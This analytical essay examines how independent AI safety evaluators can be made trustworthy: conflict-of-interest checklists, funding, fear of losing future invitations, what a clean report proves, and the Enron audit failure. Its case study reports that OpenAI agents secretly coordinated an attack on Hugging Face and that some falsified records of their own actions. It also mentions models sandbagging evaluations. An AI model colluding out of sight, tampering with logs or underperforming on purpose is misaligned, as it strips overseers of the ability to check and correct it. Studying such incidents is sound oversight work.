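His clearest point is that the checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a competitor, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The EU's rules for experts appointed by the Commission cover at least the previous 12 months, so AEF-1 is also weaker than the law in this respect.

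Bak-Coleman found cases that the checklist did not cover. One researcher on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. He links to METR's disclosures, so METR evidently told readers about the job talks even though the checklist had no question about them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others, credited a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, and its checklist did not mention the researcher's previous job.

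AEF-1 also does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Section 2.2 mentions only the developer whose system is being tested, although a rival could benefit as much from a harsh report as the developer would from a favorable one. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, so disclosure is probably enough in this case. But control by a rival should disqualify an evaluator, and adding one phrase to section 2.2 would achieve that.

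He also points out that no checklist question would reveal that an evaluator had given his shares to his sister, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The second gap is more important because a large donor can threaten an organisation's survival. A public list of major donors and their known investments in AI companies would be a reasonable addition.

Bak-Coleman documents connections but does not show that anyone changed a finding because of them. METR has published conclusions that embarrassed the companies it works with, which is some evidence against a general bias in their favour. Donors who fear AI could also push evaluators towards alarm. But the test in METR's own policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, is whether "a reasonable person" who read the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. That test does not require proof of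 bias, and under it, recent jobs and current job offers clearly belong on the checklist.

### Money and the next invitation

Most proposals for fixing conflicts of interest concern money. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They warn that repeat contracts, shares and later jobs could have a similar effect on AI evaluators. Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly for evaluation work, wrote in a September blog post quoted by CNBC that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

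Some institutions for this are starting to form. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. The nonprofit Fathom wants governments to license independent verification organisations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators without such oversight might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. In September, California's governor signed one law creating a framework for independent verification organisations and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. These appear to be the final versions of SB 813 and AB 1405.

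Bak-Coleman also points out that the hope of future access can influence what evaluators write, a problem that better funding would not solve. In his invented example, an evaluator fears that the company won't invite him back unless his report is glowing. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, similarly told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access "know that it comes at a cost." METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their Hugging Face report.

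Even a small threat to the next invitation can matter a great deal to an evaluator. Suppose that after each visit an evaluator has a 90% chance of another one, and that a refusal ends the relationship. They can expect an average of nine more visits (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If one harsh report lowers the chance of the next invitation to 60%, and later chances stay at 90%, the average falls to six (0.6 × 10), which reduces their expected future access by a third. An evaluator who takes no money would still feel this pressure, especially if they believe their visits prevent serious harm.

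A disclosure checklist can't remove that incentive, because every evaluator who hopes to return has it. The letter's protection from retaliation might cover a developer that stops inviting a critic, but the letter's examples are lawsuits and funding, and a developer can always find another reason not to renew a contract. A fixed multi-year appointment would help more, since the evaluator could publish several reports before the developer decided whether to renew. So would a rule requiring the developer to explain publicly why it ended an arrangement and to let the evaluator respond. The most complete remedy would be for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, as the European Commission can already do when it appoints experts to test a model.

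## Why do missing rules undermine trust in an evaluation body?

Almost no one who relies on a safety evaluation can examine the model or rerun the test. Most customers, legislators and journalists couldn't interpret the transcripts even if they had them. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that many important details are also legitimately confidential, so more openness would solve only part of the problem. Outsiders therefore have to judge the procedure: what the evaluators could look at, whether anyone could check their work, and what would have happened if they had found a danger.

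If the evaluator in the invented break-in test reports no danger, the model may well be harmless. But the evaluators might also have had too little access to find the danger, and without access rules, nobody outside knows how narrow their search was. A broken tool or a small token budget might explain the model's failures, and without reproducibility rules, nobody can rerun the test to find out. Or the evaluators might have found the danger and told the developer, which kept it quiet. Without escalation rules, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators found no danger or the developer concealed it.

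This argument applies mainly to reassuring reports, because no transcript can prove that a danger is absent the way one confirmed break-in proves that it exists. The reliability of a reassuring report therefore depends on how well the evaluators searched.

### What a report of no danger is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a clean report should change a reader's mind. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that the model is dangerous. Let *r* be the chance that evaluators would find a real danger and the public would hear about it. If there are no false alarms, the chance that the model is dangerous despite a clean report is

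p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

If 200 of 1,000 models (20%) are dangerous, evaluators who detect 90% of the dangerous models report 180 and miss 20. Those 20 get clean reports along with the 800 harmless models, so about 2% of the 820 models with clean reports are dangerous. The table shows the same calculation for less reliable procedures.

| Procedure | Dangers reported, out of 200 | Clean reports | Chance of danger after a clean report |
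|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators detect 90% of dangers and report them all | 180 | 820 | 2% |
| They would detect 90%, but a faulty setup hides the danger in a third of tests | 120 | 880 | 9% |
| They detect 90%, but the developer withholds half of the alarming findings | 90 | 910 | 12% |
| They detect 30% and report them all | 60 | 940 | 15% |
| They would detect 30%, a faulty setup hides a third of those, and the developer withholds half of the rest | 20 | 980 | 18% |

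All five procedures could produce a report with the same wording. In the worst case, that report should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of danger only from 20% to 18%.

The 20% figure is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. If only 2% of models were dangerous, the chance that a model was dangerous after a clean report would be about 0.2% with 90% detection and 1.4% with 30%, still a sevenfold difference. False alarms also have little effect. With the original 20% and 90% detection, wrongly flagging 5% of harmless models would raise that chance from 2.4% to 2.6%.

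A reader who doesn't know which procedure applies can only guess. One who thinks the evaluators are equally likely to detect 90% or 30% of dangers should put the risk at about 9%, which is too pessimistic if the body is careful and too optimistic if it is careless. A careful body then also has little reason to negotiate for deeper access, since readers won't trust its reports any more as a result. With a published checklist such as AEF-1, or an assurance level, readers can at least know roughly which procedure applies.

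### Does it matter who runs the body?

The formula is the same whether the evaluators work for a government, a nonprofit or a company, and all three can have reasons to stay quiet. A company wants to keep its client, and a nonprofit that takes no fees still hopes to be invited back. A government may want to protect a national industry or an ongoing investigation.

Silence from a public authority can be as hard to interpret as silence from a company. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the European Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about a hijacked German wiki, but would not say when it had arrived. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had reported on time. Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had earlier asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face attack. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer.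 OpenAI may have known of other cases, may not have finished looking, or may have been following its lawyers' advice not to reply.

An evaluation body can earn trust through its record instead of its rules, as many experts do, but only if its mistakes come to light. Suppose a body has published 20 clean reports and nobody has discovered a missed danger. If every missed danger eventually became public, this record would be strong evidence of quality. On the assumptions above, a body that detects 90% of dangers would have about a 61% chance of such a record, compared with only 4% for one that detects 30%.

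If only one missed danger in ten becomes public, the two bodies' chances of a spotless record are 95% and 74%, so such a record is weak evidence of which body is better. Missed dangers can easily stay hidden, because a dangerous ability may not show until somebody uses it.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good test of the argument because the investigators had no agreed standard to follow and published an unusually frank account of their difficulties. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a hacking test found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 did so, and around 700 took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research learned at OpenAI's offices.

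On 29 July, the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

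The plan was for a single visit of two days. It became three visits and six days.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions; the full record of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day |
| 5 and 6 August | The same 285 | How the agents reasoned about ethics and organised their work; also that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
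| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | How the agents' large joint projects developed; also that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions |

The researchers discovered the gap by picking messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages, and the result suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. After the third visit, the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

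These shares happen to match the detection rates in the calculation. If something important had happened in only one agent's run, the researchers would have had roughly a 30% chance of having that transcript in early August and a 90% chance by mid-August. A statement that they had seen no sign of it would have been much stronger evidence after the third visit than after the second.

Having the right transcripts was not enough. About 7% of the transcripts in the final set contained falsified records. If the earlier set was typical, it included around 20 such transcripts that the researchers and their AI tools overlooked. A rule that guaranteed access to the transcripts but allowed only two days to examine them might have led to the same mistake.

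No agreed rule required OpenAI to invite the researchers back. After the first visit, they proposed a broader set of data, but said they could work with what they had if they were free to describe its limits. OpenAI chose to have them use the existing data, which was faster. Their second draft warned that they could be missing important events, and OpenAI collected a fuller set. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the researchers could publicly describe the scope and terms of their work. That small right probably helped, because OpenAI knew that readers would hear about any gaps it left.

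### How far can readers rely on the findings?

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers did not have time to use much of the output from several searches. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

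METR also found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the report may describe the attackers too charitably. The researchers noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", which is fair. However, the researchers would have learned far less in six days without AI.

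Some of the figures also depend on definitions. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had a clear interest in tampering with their records, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the share at around 50%. Outsiders can't determine which figure is closer because the transcripts are private, and even the researchers couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Readers can criticise METR's methods, which it published in detail, but they can't repeat the analysis. The exact percentages therefore deserve only moderate confidence. The finding that hundreds of agents worked together is much better supported, because they left behind more than 70,000 messages and files.

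OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the agreed description of scope and terms. The researchers' private report included over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version and had the researchers paraphrase others. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers say that, apart from the gaps they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

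More worryingly, the researchers admit that a fear of deterring developers influenced the drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, and the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without that fear.

Softening findings even slightly can make a clean report less reliable. If evaluators who detect 90% of dangers leave out one alarming finding in ten, the chance of danger after a clean report rises from 2.4% to 4.5%. A guaranteed right to investigate serious incidents would remove much of the reason to soften findings, because evaluators could no longer be shut out of the next investigation for writing a harsh report.

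The researchers also praised OpenAI warmly. It gave them access while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and eventually let them process data at ten times the initial speed. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and thought the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". Their praise is fairly credible because they also listed many limitations, even though evaluators who depend on good relations with developers have a reason to be generous.

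The case counts against the claim that an evaluation body cannot be trusted without rules. Few rules were in place, yet readers can trust much of the report because the researchers measured what they were missing and were free to publish the results. They could do so only because OpenAI kept cooperating, which nobody could have counted on when the first visit began.

### Arthur Andersen had written rules

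The collapse of the American energy company Enron in 2001 shows that written rules are not enough. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, worked under far more detailed rules than any AI evaluator does today. The law required Enron to have its accounts audited, so it could not just stop inviting auditors. Professional standards covered the evidence Andersen had to gather, the records it had to keep, and its independence from the client. Andersen also had an internal group of experts whom its auditors could consult on difficult accounting questions.

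But Andersen had strong reasons to keep Enron happy. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company. When Carl Bass, a member of the expert group, objected to some of Enron's accounting, the audit team overruled him. In 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off Enron work. That autumn, as federal regulators began to investigate Enron, Andersen staff destroyed large numbers of documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had lost almost all its business.

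Andersen therefore had some version of all three kinds of rules: access to Enron's books, a duty to keep records, and a route for raising concerns. The people who controlled that route, however, could ignore a warning without immediate consequences. In terms of the calculation, some of Andersen's experts detected problems, but the chance that the public would hear about them was low.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and barred the firms from selling many consulting services to companies they audit. The act also moved the choice of auditor from management to a committee of independent directors. The main change was that an outside body now checked audit firms' work.

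Paskov and colleagues want a similar check for AI. Their proposed EU taskforce would set standards of conduct for outside evaluators, approve and periodically review the evaluators, and audit the methods and results of evaluations. Under the White House Accord, a board committee receives the auditor's report, but nobody inspects the auditor. An evaluator under the accord could therefore repeat Andersen's mistakes, and it would be bound by fewer rules than Andersen was.

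Unlike a financial auditor, who can compare a company's figures with bank statements and invoices, an AI evaluator has no independent record of what a model can do. An evaluator who follows every rule honestly may still miss a danger, so AI evaluation needs better tests as well as supervision of the people who run them.

Enron also shows why rules are useful even when people break them. Because auditing standards were written down, investigators could compare Andersen's conduct with what the firm should have done. An AI evaluator who quietly softened a finding today might not have broken any rule.

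### Could rules do harm if they come too early?

Rules written now might lock evaluators into weak methods. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could hold back a young, fast-changing field, and that standards may do harm if nobody can adapt them quickly. Extra procedures could also discourage new evaluators from joining a field that already has too few, and leave existing evaluators less time to try new methods.

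The recent history of programming tests supports this concern. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro only from February to July 2026, so a rule requiring it would have been out of date within five months. The yearly review that Paskov and colleagues suggest would probably have been too slow, although they would also allow special reviews after an alert.

The problem is much smaller for rules about procedure. A requirement to name the checkpoint, record the number of attempts and keep the transcripts would have worked equally well before and after July. So would a rule that an emergency finding must reach a named person within an hour. An evaluation body can set these requirements now and leave the choice of tests to the evaluators, as long as they explain their choice.

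Waiting is also harmful because developers will write the rules in the meantime. In October, Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that early habits become a kind of "soft law" that limits what regulators can realistically require later. For example, a legal minimum of 20 days of access will look extreme if four days has become normal.

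### Would strict terms drive developers away?

Developers might respond to strict terms by refusing outside evaluations. METR marks each assessment on its website as a partnership or as having no company involvement. All its listed assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic models are partnerships. Those without company involvement cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are available to download. If OpenAI had rejected stricter terms in July, the public would have had only the company's own account of how its agents behaved.

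Some loss of cooperation may be worth accepting. Suppose evaluators can detect 90% of dangers under strict terms and only 30% under loose terms, and that every developer accepts the loose terms. Evaluators would find more dangers under the strict terms if more than a third of the developers with dangerous models agreed to them. But those developers are the most likely to refuse, so the evaluation body can't assume that enough of them will agree.

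A refusal can also be evidence that a model is dangerous, if the public knows about it. Suppose that developers accept strict terms for 80% of harmless models but only 40% of dangerous ones. If 200 of 1,000 models were dangerous, developers would refuse the terms for 120 dangerous models and 160 harmless ones. Learning of a refusal would then raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 43%. This inference requires that developers have some idea of which models are dangerous, and that the body announces whom it asked and who declined. When companies can leave without notice, as they could during METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, refusing has very little consequence for them.

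Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the idea that trade secrets justify refusing access. She points out that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. This is a good answer to the claim that confidentiality makes access impossible, but a weaker one to the fear that voluntary cooperation will end, because nuclear operators and aircraft makers need a regulator's approval to do business.

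A body without legal powers is safest demanding only a few things at first and insisting on the right to disclose what it was not given. That right places little burden on a cooperative developer, and it appears to have improved the Hugging Face investigation. The body can ask for more as other developers accept the same terms.

### Can rules create trust that nobody has earned?

Formal rules could also make an evaluation look better than it is. Paskov and colleagues caution against a "false sense of security", especially because it will be hard to measure whether standards work. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". If a body follows an impressive rulebook but detects only 30% of dangers, readers may assume that it detects 90%. They would then put the chance of danger after a clean report at 2% when it is 15%.

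An evaluator's name can have the same effect. OpenAI published its own account of the attack on the same day as the outside researchers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* said that work by METR and Redwood had informed the company's analysis. The researchers had not seen the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, but a hurried reader might take the mention of their work as an endorsement. An agreement should let evaluators see any passage that mentions their work before the developer publishes it, and correct it if it is misleading.

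The best protection against unearned trust is to measure how well the evaluators perform. An independent group could give them a mix of models, some with a dangerous ability the group had hidden, and publish how many of those the evaluators identified. With ten such models, a body that detects 90% of dangers would identify nine on average, and one that detects 30% would identify three. The sandbagging contest was a small version of this test, and the evaluators caught only one of the two underperforming models. Planted dangers may be easier to find than real ones, so evaluators should treat their score as an upper estimate.

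Such a test can't measure how many findings a developer suppresses. For that, the body could list every evaluation in a public register before the first run, with a due date for its report. Medical researchers similarly register clinical trials to make unpublished results easier to notice. If the register listed 50 evaluations and only 40 reports had appeared on time, readers would know that ten were missing and could ask why. They would still depend on the evaluators to learn whether a published report had omitted an important finding.
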